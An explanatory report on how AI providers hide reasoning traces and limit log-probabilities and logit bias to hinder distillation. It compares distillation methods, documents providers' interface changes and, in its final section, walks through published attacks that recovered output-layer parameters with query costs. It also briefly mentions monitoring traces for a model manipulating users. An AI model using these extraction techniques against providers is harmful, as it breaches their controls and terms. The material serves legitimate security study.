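# Hiding chain of thought and log-probabilities to make model outputs less useful for distillation

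## What a language model's interface returns and how distillation uses it

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that run faster and cost less. Outsiders who can query a model can also distill it by saving its replies and training on them. In *Adversarial Distillation*, the Frontier Model Forum uses the title phrase to mean outsiders copying a model's capabilities this way, often covertly and against the developer's terms of use.

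A company that sells access to a closed model, one whose weights it keeps private, has to return the model's replies because customers are paying for them, but it can withhold other outputs. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word fragment, and many models write long working notes before they answer. Developers now hide or cut down both, partly so that rivals cannot train on them.

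### From a prompt to a token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of five tokens (mat, sofa, floor, roof and moon) is given the prompt "The cat sat on the". The model first turns the prompt into a list of numbers, its internal state. The length of that list is the hidden dimension. In this example, the hidden dimension is two and the state is (2, 1).

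The last weight matrix, called the output layer, has one row of weights for each token. Multiplying a row by the state gives that token's logit, a raw score. If the row for "mat" is (1.5, 1), its logit is 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 4. Rows of (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) give the other tokens logits of 3, 2, 1 and −1.

A function named softmax then turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

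p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The total here is 85.16, so the probability of "mat" is 54.60 / 85.16 = 0.641. The model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. A log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of a probability. A token's log-probability equals its logit minus a constant (here 4.44), so two tokens' log-probabilities differ by the same amount as their logits.

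Real models have the same structure but are much larger. The LLaMA models, for example, have hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*).

How much of this reaches the user depends on the interface. Three possible interfaces would show the following for the cat prompt, if the model happened to draw "mat":

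| Token | Logit (internal) | Full probabilities | Top two log-probabilities | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 4 | 0.641 | −0.44 | mat |
| sofa | 3 | 0.236 | −1.44 | |
| floor | 2 | 0.087 | | |
| roof | 1 | 0.032 | | |
| moon | −1 | 0.004 | | |

The user can work out from the top two log-probabilities that the other three tokens have a combined probability of 0.123, but not how it is divided among them. A user who gets only text can estimate the probabilities by repeating the request and counting how often each token appears. In a thousand runs, "mat" would appear about 641 times and "moon" about four times, so good estimates take many requests, especially for rare tokens. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, a user can request the log-probabilities of up to 20 tokens at each position, though support differs between models.

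The same page describes logit bias, a setting that lets users add a number between −100 and 100 to chosen tokens' logits before the model samples. A bias of −100 in effect bans a token, and a bias of 100 forces it. Users set it to keep a word out of a reply or to limit the reply to a few options.

A user who can adjust logits and see log-probabilities can also recover numbers that the interface would otherwise leave out. Suppose "moon" is missing from the top-two interface's original reply, and the user adds 6 to its logit. The logit rises from −1 to 5, and the interface now returns log-probabilities of −0.45 for "moon" and −1.45 for "mat". "Moon" leads by 1, so subtracting the added 6 shows that its original logit was 5 below that of "mat".

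### Reasoning traces and summaries

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. This full working, called the reasoning trace, is made of ordinary tokens, sampled as just described. An interface may replace the trace with a shorter reasoning summary or show nothing at all. The sample problem on Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* is to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The trace below is invented, but the summary follows the steps of the one on that page.

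| | Text |
|---|---|
| Trace | Look for common factors. 462 is even, 1071 is odd, so 2 is out. Both divide by 3: 357 and 154. By 9? 462 doesn't. Dividing is quicker. 1071 − 2 × 462 = 147. 462 − 3 × 147 = 21. 147 is 7 × 21, nothing left over. So 21. Check: 21 × 51 = 1071 and 21 × 22 = 462. Good. |
| Summary | Euclid's algorithm: remainders 147, then 21, then 0. |
| Answer | 21 |

The summary keeps the method but drops the false start, the decision to switch and the check. Little is lost here because the problem is short enough for a reader to rebuild the missing steps. For longer problems, the summary omits more. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

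Anthropic uses a separate model to summarize the reasoning trace and charges the customer for every token of the original, even if none of it is shown. Some providers also return an encrypted reasoning block, which is a copy of the trace that the customer can't read. The customer's software sends this block back with the next request so that the model can continue from where it stopped.

### Three forms of distillation

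The original form, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced in 2015, trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, explain the appeal with a picture labelled "cat". A teacher might give it 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit, which tells the student that this cat looks more like a fox than like a dog. The label alone would not. For language models the developer applies the same idea at each token position, and minimises a measure of the distance between the two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

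D(teacher ‖ student) = sum over tokens of p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student)

It is zero only when the two agree. The sum runs over the teacher's vocabulary, so the student needs the same vocabulary as well as the teacher's probabilities. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that closed models usually offer neither the full distribution nor a shared tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. A rival whose model splits text differently would therefore have trouble using this form even if the interface returned every probability.

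Training on text the teacher wrote requires much less information from the teacher. The developer collects prompts and replies and trains the student to predict each reply token by token. *SODA* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach when the teacher is a proprietary model. If the replies include the reasoning trace, the student is trained on the working as well as the answer. If the trace is hidden, the student sees only the answer to the divisor problem, 21, and perhaps a line of summary.

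The cat prompt shows how the two forms differ for a student that still gives each of the five tokens a probability of 0.2. Each training step changes the student's logits in proportion to the gap between the target and current probabilities. If the target is the teacher's probabilities, the gaps are +0.441 for "mat", +0.036 for "sofa" and −0.196 for "moon". If the target is only the teacher's text, "mat", the gaps are +0.8 for "mat" and −0.2 for every other token. The logit for "sofa" then falls as much as the one for "moon", although the teacher gives "sofa" the second-highest probability.

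Over many sampled replies the error cancels. The teacher writes "sofa" about 24% of the time, so the average push is the same as with full probabilities. The AI company Thinking Machines makes this point more generally in *On-Policy Distillation*, which says that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution and leads to the same objective. On this view, log-probabilities mainly reduce the number of samples the distiller needs, and they contain no knowledge that the text could never convey. The reduction can be large, because a long prefix hardly ever occurs twice, so the student usually sees only one sampled token at each position.

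In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores text that the student writes. The two other forms, when they train on the teacher's text, don't prepare the student for its own mistakes, because after one wrong step it is in a situation the teacher's text doesn't cover. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. On-policy distillation is more like having the grandmaster grade each of the novice's own moves.

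The grade for a token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. If the student with equal probabilities writes "moon", the grade is −5.44 − (−1.61) = −3.83, which strongly discourages that word. The grade for "sofa" would be +0.17. In Thinking Machines' mathematics experiment, training with these grades took 9 to 30 times less computation than reaching the same score by training on more teacher text, although the computation for teacher text was extrapolated.

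In on-policy distillation, the distiller needs the teacher's log-probabilities for tokens that the student chose, but the log-probabilities that OpenAI documents are for tokens in the model's own reply. A distiller could send the student's text one prefix at a time and read the list of log-probabilities returned for the next token. This would take one request per token, and it would give no value whenever the student's token was not on the list.

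Students may not need the teacher's exact probabilities. *Order-Only On-Policy Distillation* (Han, Wu and Huang, 2026) separates three levels of information: the token the teacher picks, its ranking of the candidates, and their probabilities. In the experiments, students wrote their own solutions and were trained only to reproduce the order of the teacher's top eight tokens at each position. Across six teacher–student pairs, they scored 0.3 to 2.9 points higher, averaged over three mathematics contests, than students trained on the probabilities of the same eight tokens. An interface that made the probabilities less precise but kept the tokens in order would still return the information this method uses.

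The two restrictions therefore fall on different forms of distillation:

| Form | Needs from the teacher | If log-probabilities go | If the trace goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Probabilities at each position, shared vocabulary | Blocked | No targets for the reasoning, only for the answer |
| Training on teacher text | Text | Unaffected | Answers and summaries remain |
| Scoring student text | Log-probabilities of the student's tokens | Token grades blocked, verdicts in words remain | Largely unaffected, since the student writes its own reasoning |

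Verdicts in words make a version of on-policy distillation possible even when an interface returns only text. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes two methods. The first trains a separate judge to tell the teacher's replies from the student's and rewards the student for replies that pass as the teacher's. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this beat plain training on teacher text at equal training budgets. The second compares teacher and student replies to list criteria for each prompt, then rewards the student for meeting them. Both methods give the student one grade for a whole reply, which shows that something went wrong but not at which token. A distiller can also ask the teacher to mark the student's replies.

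### Copying a capability and recovering parameters

An attacker might query a model to recover the numbers inside it, such as the ten that make up the toy output layer above, rather than to train a student. Carlini and colleagues draw on an earlier distinction between accuracy and fidelity. An attack aimed at accuracy succeeds if the copy performs as well as the target on some set of tasks, while one aimed at fidelity succeeds only if the copy behaves the same as the target on every input.

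Rivals who distill a model mostly want accuracy. A student can match its teacher at mathematics with a different architecture, a different size and none of the teacher's weights. Parameter recovery instead applies algebra to exact outputs. Carlini and colleagues used it to recover the output layer, or just its width, from deployed models. Neither can answer questions on its own, but both reveal the model's hidden dimension, which often correlates with its total size.

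Restricting log-probabilities and logit bias affects both algebraic extraction and distillation, but success against one is poor evidence of success against the other. An interface that returns only text withholds the precise numbers that algebraic extraction needs, but it doesn't hinder training on the teacher's text.

### Why count queries

A distiller can train on any answers a model gives, so restricting what the interface returns is unlikely to make distillation impossible. A restriction is better judged by how much more data a distiller must collect to train an equally good student. According to the Frontier Model Forum, what the student can do depends partly on the number of outputs an attacker can obtain and on computing power.

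Providers partly control that number by charging per token and limiting how many requests an account can send in a given period. Carlini and colleagues therefore measure an attack in both tokens, which cost money, and queries, which take time. The query ratio measures a restriction's protection as the number of queries needed with the restriction divided by the number needed without it, for the same student performance.

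Whether a given ratio matters depends on the size of the operation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies together made over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A ratio of two would raise that to 32 million, which would mainly add expense. A ratio of a hundred would raise it to 1.6 billion, which would be hard to pay for and hard to hide, since request volume is one of the signs providers can use to detect a campaign. Per-account caps are weaker than they look because a campaign can spread its requests across many accounts. CNAS also mentions a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

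Queries are not equally useful for distillation. A reply with ten thousand tokens of reasoning gives a student model far more to learn from than the answer "21" alone. A customer who receives only "21" still pays for the hidden tokens, so a restriction can raise the price of each useful token even if the number of requests stays the same. The ratio of queries needed with and without the restriction also assumes that both students can reach the same level of performance. If a student trained only on answers stops improving below the level of one trained on full traces, extra queries cannot close the gap, and the ratio has no finite value.

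## What developers show and hide, according to their own documents

### OpenAI hides o1's reasoning

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It hid the model's reasoning traces from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. But *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the model, included o1-preview's original traces for several difficult problems.

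OpenAI said it had weighed several factors, including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces. It explained only the last. A developer who reads a model's trace may notice, for instance, that the model is trying to manipulate the user. This works only if the trace is legible and faithfully reflects how the model reaches its answer. OpenAI therefore argued that it could not train the traces to follow its policies or please users, because the model needs freedom to write its thoughts unaltered. Without that training, a trace may contain text that OpenAI did not want to show customers.

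Only the final step of this argument is a reason to hide the traces. A developer could leave them untrained, monitor them and still publish them if it accepted an occasional objectionable passage. Competitive advantage is the factor most closely related to distillation, but the announcement never mentions distillation.

OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages. To partly make up for them, it taught the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. A distiller can therefore still collect part of the trace's content by saving the answers.

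Monitoring was only an option for OpenAI in 2024, but the company has since adopted it. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists it among the safeguards for OpenAI's agents, along with safety training, behavioural testing and code review.

### From open traces to summaries

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that lets anyone download its weights and read its traces. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, queried R1 through its commercial interface and obtained its actual traces, which averaged 6,131 tokens. A public dataset named OpenThoughts-114k pairs questions in mathematics, science, programming and logic with R1's traces and answers, so a distiller can get R1's reasoning on those questions without querying the model.

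Anthropic also started by showing its model's reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returned its full thinking, as Anthropic calls the trace, while the Claude 4 models released that May returned summaries. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, compares the two. Claude 4 still sent the full thinking to the customer's software, but encrypted, in a field named "signature".

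Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, an earlier documentation page, described the signature field as a cryptographic token that verifies that Claude wrote the thinking. Anthropic now describes it as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, and notes that signatures are much longer in Claude 4 and later models.

Google also switched from showing raw thoughts to showing summaries within one generation of models, Gemini 2.5. According to Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, all three companies had replaced readable traces with encrypted reasoning blocks by July 2026, and users could read either a heavily shortened summary of the reasoning or none of it.

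### Tighter defaults and rules in 2026

Anthropic's interface returns summaries of the model's reasoning by default for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. For Claude Opus 4.7 and nearly every model since, it returns an empty field unless the developer requests the summary. Anthropic says it chose the empty field for speed, because the server can skip the summary and start sending the answer sooner.

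A customer who asks Claude to write out its reasoning in the answer may now get a refusal. Anthropic categorizes these refusals as "reasoning_extraction", a category that applies to Claude Fable 5.2 and several other recent models. Customers can't turn off reasoning on Fable 5.2, so they must pay for text they aren't shown.

Some customers may have had more access than others. In *The text in Claude Code's extended thinking*, a blog post about the logs that Anthropic's coding tool saves, McCanna reported that Anthropic's documentation offered the full thinking to customers with an enterprise agreement. According to Anthropic's current page, no display setting returns the full thinking.

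Agents work through long tasks by calling software tools, and a user who sees only an empty reasoning field can't tell what the agent is doing. Several Claude models now write short progress notes for the user between tool calls. In August 2026 Anthropic added a test setting that shows summaries of these notes, usually a sentence or two each, while keeping the reasoning hidden. The user still pays for the full notes.

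Anthropic next announced in *Preserved thinking* that new accounts could no longer change the earlier messages, tools or instructions around an encrypted block in a continuing conversation. Attackers had made such changes to try to extract the hidden reasoning. The rule started with Claude Fable 5.1 and three other models, and it covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2.

Developers also have to request summaries in OpenAI's interface. A forum thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, quotes the reference page, which offers the values "auto", "concise" and "detailed" and recommends summaries for debugging and understanding the model's reasoning. In another thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, an apparent staff member wrote that OpenAI must first verify the customer's organisation. The same person confirmed that the o3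 models sometimes left the summary out, particularly when the request included tools. Encrypted blocks are also optional. According to the specification quoted in *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, OpenAI's interface fills the encrypted_content field when the developer's request lists it.

OpenAI introduced a restriction much like Anthropic's with GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) that the interface ties each encrypted block to the conversation that produced it and discards the block if the customer edits an earlier message.

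Three days later OpenAI's revised usage policy took effect. It forbids customers from using OpenAI's models or their outputs to build a competing model, including by writing training data or tasks, grading, ranking and filtering data. The ban on grading would cover a distiller who asks the model to judge a student model's replies. The policy also forbids attempts to extract protected reasoning. Both bans apply even if the customer is working for someone else and trains no model itself.

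### What current interfaces return

| Model | Full trace | Summary | Encrypted block | Log-probabilities | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | No | Yes | Yes | Up to 20 per position, depending on the model | −100 to 100, set per token |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | On request | Yes | None described | None described |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (July 2026) | No | Summary or nothing | Yes | Not established | Not established |
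| DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K3.1 Pro on the user's own hardware | Yes | Not needed | None | Whole vocabulary | Any value |

The last two entries for GPT-6.2 come from OpenAI's reference page for its chat interface, which covers many models, so GPT-6.2 may not support everything it lists. The Gemini row comes from Panfilov and colleagues, whose comparison of Google's models did not include Gemini 4. The last row follows from having the weights, since anyone who runs a model can read every logit it computes and change any of them before sampling. A company that hosts the same model for others can return less.

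OpenAI's documented maximum of 20 log-probabilities does not reliably indicate what a given model returns. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user requested 20 log-probabilities per position from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.4 returned them, but GPT-5.4 mini did not. This is one user's test, and OpenAI may have changed either model since.

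The request in that test covered log-probabilities for the output text, which the customer can already see, but not for the tokens of a hidden trace.

In 2024, OpenAI and Google also changed what their interfaces let users do with log-probabilities and logit bias, in response to attacks that recovered output-layer parameters.

Anthropic's documentation on thinking describes no way to request log-probabilities or set logit bias. The company's newest models also reject changes to the sampling settings, which control how a model picks a token from its probabilities. One of these settings, temperature, divides every logit by a chosen number before softmax. In the cat example from the previous section, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would halve the logits, and "moon" would appear about 36 times in a thousand runs instead of four. A user could then measure its frequency much more easily and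 convert the result back to a temperature of 1.

Another setting, top_p, limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Anthropic fixes it at 0.99 on these models. For the cat prompt, "mat", "sofa", "floor" and "roof" have a combined probability of 0.996, so an interface with this setting would never return "moon", even over many requests. Anthropic lists these rules under compatibility limits and does not present them there as a defence against distillation. But they remove some of the information about rare tokens that users could otherwise collect from repeated text outputs.

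### How summaries are made and what they omit

In Anthropic's interface, a separate model summarizes the reasoning. The model that did the reasoning never receives this summary and works from the decrypted original in later turns, so an error in the summary doesn't affect the answer. Anthropic says its summaries keep the key ideas and arrive with little delay.

For Claude Opus and Sonnet models up to and including version 4.6, the first few lines of a reasoning summary are more detailed than the rest. Anthropic describes this detail as useful for developers improving their prompts. With Claude Mythos Preview, the summarizer shortens the reasoning from the first token.

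OpenAI has not published how it produces summaries, but Zhang and colleagues measured their length for GPT-5.4 mini. The interface reports the total number of tokens billed, including hidden ones, so they subtracted the visible tokens to get the length of each trace. Excluding replies with empty summaries, the median summary had about 592 tokens, and the median trace was about 4.2 times as long as its summary.

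A token count doesn't show how much useful content is missing. A trace may repeat itself or follow a dead end for several paragraphs, and a summary can drop that text without losing a step of the solution. A summary can also keep the headings of an argument and lose the calculations, as in one of the GPT-5.4 mini replies that Zhang and colleagues print.

The question gives two vectors, a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2), and asks for the number k that makes ka + b parallel to a − 3b. The summary contains a plan to compute one expression and then the other, set up a proportion and solve it, along with a stated aim of making each step clear. It contains no numbers from the calculation, and it garbles the first expression as "k as a + b".

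The visible answer contains the full derivation. It works out ka + b = (k − 3, 2k + 2) and a − 3b = (10, −4), sets (k − 3)/10 equal to (2k + 2)/(−4), and solves for k = −1/3. The summary would add almost nothing for a student model trained on this answer. The student would not be trained on any attempts, doubts or checks that appear only in the full trace. There may be very few of these for a problem this short, but on a hard problem the trace may contain most of the useful work.

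GPT-5.4 mini's summaries also share a recognisable style. About 97% are in the first person, 93% have sections with bold headings and 72% contain mathematical notation in LaTeX. Zhang and colleagues prompted a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to summarise R1's traces in the same style. Its summaries had a median length of 537 tokens. They closely matched GPT-5.4 mini's in their use of the first person and bold headings, but somewhat more of them (79%) contained LaTeX. An outsider can therefore produce realistic pairs of trace and summary without knowing OpenAI's method, although the similar style doesn't prove that the two summarisers keep the same reasoning steps.

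### Reasons the developers give

By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were citing distillation as a reason to protect reasoning. Anthropic's documentation on thinking says only that summaries help in "preventing misuse", but the notice about preserved thinking says the change is meant to protect against distillation.

In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, OpenAI called the reasoning trace "protected reasoning". It said it guards the trace because extracting it can reveal information that the model withheld from its final answer and can help others reproduce the model's capabilities.

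Anthropic considers reasoning the part of Claude's output that distillers want most, 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, names reasoning extraction as one of the adversarial distillation methods most urgent to address.

The companies' main argument for preventing such copying is safety. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) argued that a student is likely to acquire the teacher's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. It also warned that foreign laboratories could pass those abilities on to military, intelligence and surveillance systems. The company's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) said that companies had released distilled models without proportionate safeguards. Its example was Zhipu, a Chinese company that Anthropic accused of distilling the cyber capabilities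 of leading US models.

In November, OpenAI made a similar case in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. As 日本時事新聞 summarizes it, a model that finds weaknesses in software can help both defenders and attackers, and one that assists biologists can also assist someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI trains its own models to refuse harmful requests, but a model that copies their abilities may not copy the refusals.

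This argument supports hiding traces in particular only if the trace gives a student abilities that it would not get from answers and summaries, and the student's developer leaves out comparable safeguards. Training experiments could test the first condition. A laboratory that developed the same abilities by itself could also leave out the safeguards, so the harm specific to distillation is that it lets such a laboratory gain those abilities sooner and more cheaply.

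Distillation also harms the teacher model's developer commercially, because it saves a rival time and money. Both companies acknowledge this. OpenAI listed competitive advantage as a factor in 2024, and Anthropic complains that distillers acquire frontier capabilities for a fraction of the usual cost. According to 许, Anthropic also says that turning away distillers, with traffic of trillions of tokens, has cost it meaningful revenue. A company could accept that loss to prevent misuse or to protect its lead, so the loss is weak evidence of which motive weighs more.

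The design of the restrictions is somewhat more informative. A company that only wanted to keep unpleasant text away from ordinary users could just show a summary. Refusing requests to repeat the reasoning, and discarding encrypted blocks when a customer edits the conversation, make sense mainly as defenses against people trying to collect reasoning traces. Returning no summary by default fits Anthropic's explanation about speed, since anyone, including a distiller, can get the summary by changing one setting.

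### Reasons that others infer

Researchers and commentators often say that developers hide reasoning traces to protect intellectual property. Zhang and colleagues first mention the risk to intellectual property, then add that traces may expose system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model), safety policies or private information from the conversation. Panfilov and colleagues also mention intellectual property, and they note that a trace may contain harmful material even when the model refuses a request in its answer. They add that a trace may show competitors how the developer trained the model or how its refusals work.

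OpenAI's remark about information withheld from the final answer is close to some of these concerns, but the company did not go into system prompts or refusal methods when it explained its decision in 2024. Keeping these private is a plausible benefit of hiding a trace, but an outside account of that benefit is weak evidence that it motivated OpenAI.

Panfilov and colleagues also suggest that providers send customers the reasoning in encrypted form so that the customer's software stores it and the provider doesn't have to. The encryption lets the provider check that nobody has altered it. Anthropic's earlier documentation partly supports this. Anthropic said there that it handled thinking blocks as it did because its interface keeps no record between requests and because it wanted to let Claude reason with few internal restrictions while maintaining its safety standards.

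In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, an engineer's commentary on OpenAI's November document, O'Shei (2026) thinks leading laboratories may be starting to treat reasoning tokens as proprietary, like model weights. O'Shei objects that customers pay for these tokens and need them to supervise agents. The comparison with weights describes the companies' behaviour well, but OpenAI justified its measures by citing the danger of spreading abilities useful in cyberattacks.

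It is harder to tell from recent statements why developers restrict log-probabilities. The defences that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in autumn 2026 concern reasoning traces and the accounts that try to collect them. Neither 日本時事新聞 nor 许 mentions log-probabilities when describing these defences. On OpenAI's forum, the user whose request to GPT-5.4 mini failed could not tell whether OpenAI had prohibited it or the interface had a fault, and asked for an error message to make this clear.

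## Attacks that recovered output-layer parameters from live interfaces

In early 2024 two research groups showed that log-probabilities and logit bias, used together, exposed part of the model behind an interface. Carlini and colleagues ran their attack on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). Both attacks depend on the shape of the output layer, which turns a short internal state into a much longer list of logits.

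### Why stacked replies reveal the hidden dimension

A model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens computes all 100,000 logits at each position from the same 4,096 numbers, so the logits can't take every combination of values.

The toy output layer from the first section has five rows, one per token, and two columns. Suppose an attacker can read all five logits for three prompts:

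| Token | The cat sat on the | The astronaut landed on the | The cow jumped over the |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| sofa | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| floor | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| roof | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| moon | −1 | 3 | 5 |

The model computed these columns from the states (2, 1), (−2, 1) and (−2, 3). The attacker never sees these states but can find out that the third column equals the first plus twice the second. For "moon", −1 + 2 × 3 = 5. Any further prompt's column will also be a mixture of the first two columns, because each state is a pair of numbers and the first two states can be combined to make any other pair. If the five logits were unrelated, a third column would almost never be such a mixture.

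In matrix form, Q = W × H, where Q is the table of logits, W is the output layer, and H contains the unknown states, one column per prompt. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a weighted sum of the others. W has *h* columns, where *h* is the hidden dimension, so the rank of Q can't exceed *h*. If W has rank *h*, the rank of Q reaches *h* once the attacker has collected *h* prompts with independent states.

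Both groups measured the rank with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions and gives each a size, called its singular value. The toy table has singular values of 7.6, 5.6 and 0, so its rank is two. In a real model, rounding errors turn the zeros into small positive numbers, so Carlini and colleagues sorted the singular values and looked for the largest ratio between neighbours. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the number of sizeable values grew with each new prompt until it reached 2,048 and then stopped.

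The method estimated the hidden dimension to within one for five of six open models, the largest of which was LLaMA 65B. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but appeared to have 757 because it uses the other 11 directions so weakly that rounding hid them. Compressing LLaMA 7B's weights to 8 or 4 bits didn't protect it, as the method found the same dimension after the same number of queries.

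### From the rank to the weights

The toy table also contains most of the output layer. Its first two columns equal W multiplied by the first two states, so they are a transformed copy of W in which the row for "mat" is (4, −2) instead of (1.5, 1). An attack that collects more replies than it needs can take the copy from the singular value decomposition instead, which is more numerically precise.

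The attacker can't find out which version is right by sending more queries. A model with the row (4, −2) for "mat" and a state of (1, 0) for the cat prompt also gives "mat" a logit of 4. Two models with different output layers can return identical logits for every prompt if the weights in their earlier layers differ to match. The attacker therefore recovers W × G, where G is an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. To check their copies of the open models, Carlini and colleagues used the real weights to find the best-fitting G and measured the remaining error. It was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for random weights.

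Most models rescale the internal state to a fixed length before the output layer, which narrows this ambiguity. The states then lie on a sphere, so the logits lie on a high-dimensional ellipse. An attacker who fits that ellipse learns W up to a rotation, which leaves about half as many numbers unknown.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) report in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that the number of queries for this extra step grows slightly faster than the cube of the hidden dimension, and the computation grows with its sixth power. For a hidden dimension of 4,096, the sixth power is about 5 × 10²¹. They fitted the ellipse of a model with a hidden dimension of 64 and consider the method infeasible for production models.

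### Rebuilding every logit from five log-probabilities

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial interface that returned full lists of logits. OpenAI's interface returned the five highest log-probabilities and let users bias up to 300 tokens. An attacker could still rebuild the full list a few tokens at a time, using the method from the "moon" example in the first section.

The attacker picks a reference token, usually the likeliest one, and adds a large bias B to four others so that all five appear in the reply. For each of the four:

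logit of token − logit of reference = logprob of token − logprob of reference − B

Softmax subtracts the same constant from both tokens' logits, so the constant cancels. Each query gives four logits relative to the reference, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt.

Recovering the full output layer requires at least as many prompts as the hidden dimension. For a hidden dimension of 4,096, that is about 102 million queries. Finding only the dimension takes far fewer queries, because the attacker needs just over 4,096 tokens for each prompt instead of all 100,000. At about 1,024 queries for each of 4,096 prompts, the total is about 4.2 million, though a real attack would need slightly more.

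Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries by using each one to cover several prompts. They gave one token such a large bias that the model kept repeating it, and gave four others a somewhat smaller bias. Each repetition added a token to the text, which in effect created a new prompt, and the interface returned five log-probabilities at every step.

OpenAI's interface could return slightly different log-probabilities for the same request, as if several copies of the model took turns replying. To identify which copy had replied, Finlayson and colleagues left two tokens unbiased in every query and compared the difference between their log-probabilities. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimated that collecting enough full lists of log-probabilities would cost $512 if replies never varied and $2,724 if there were four copies.

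Returning fewer log-probabilities would not have stopped the attack. Suppose an interface shows only the top token's log-probability and lets users lower a token's logit by exactly 1 or leave it unchanged. Lowering "sofa" raises the log-probability of the top token, "mat", from −0.44 to −0.28. From that shift, the attacker can calculate that "sofa" had a probability of 0.236. This method takes one query per token, but it is much less precise than reading five log-probabilities, partly because lowering a rare token hardly changes the top token's log-probability.

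### Attacking with logit bias alone

An attacker can also recover logits without log-probabilities. When the temperature is 0, the model always returns the token with the highest logit. If that token is "mat", and "moon" replaces it once the attacker raises the bias on "moon" past 5, then the original logit for "moon" was 5 lower than the one for "mat". The attacker can find that threshold by trying 50, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, halving the remaining range with each query. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, this search took about 10 queries per logit and recovered roughly 7 bits of precision. *Language Model Inversion* (2023), a paper on recovering hidden prompts, had already described ways to extract log-probabilities with logit bias.

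Biasing many tokens in the same query gave much better results. If "moon" wins, its biased logit must be at least as high as every other token's, which gives the attacker one inequality per token. The attacker uses these to narrow the range for each logit, then chooses new biases that give all the tokens a similar chance of winning. This version needed 3.7 queries per logit and recovered 18 bits.

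There is little room to reduce the number of queries, because a reply that is one of 300 possible tokens carries only about 8 bits of information. Carlini and colleagues calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that any attack with this precision needs about three queries per logit.

For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bias-only attack takes about 370,000 queries per prompt, compared with 25,000 when the interface also returns five log-probabilities. Withholding the log-probabilities therefore meant the attack needed about 15 times as many queries. This ratio is only for recovering logits and doesn't apply to training a student.

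### Results on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues attacked models that OpenAI offered on 1 January 2024, using the method that reads four new logits at each position:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of the full output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
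| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

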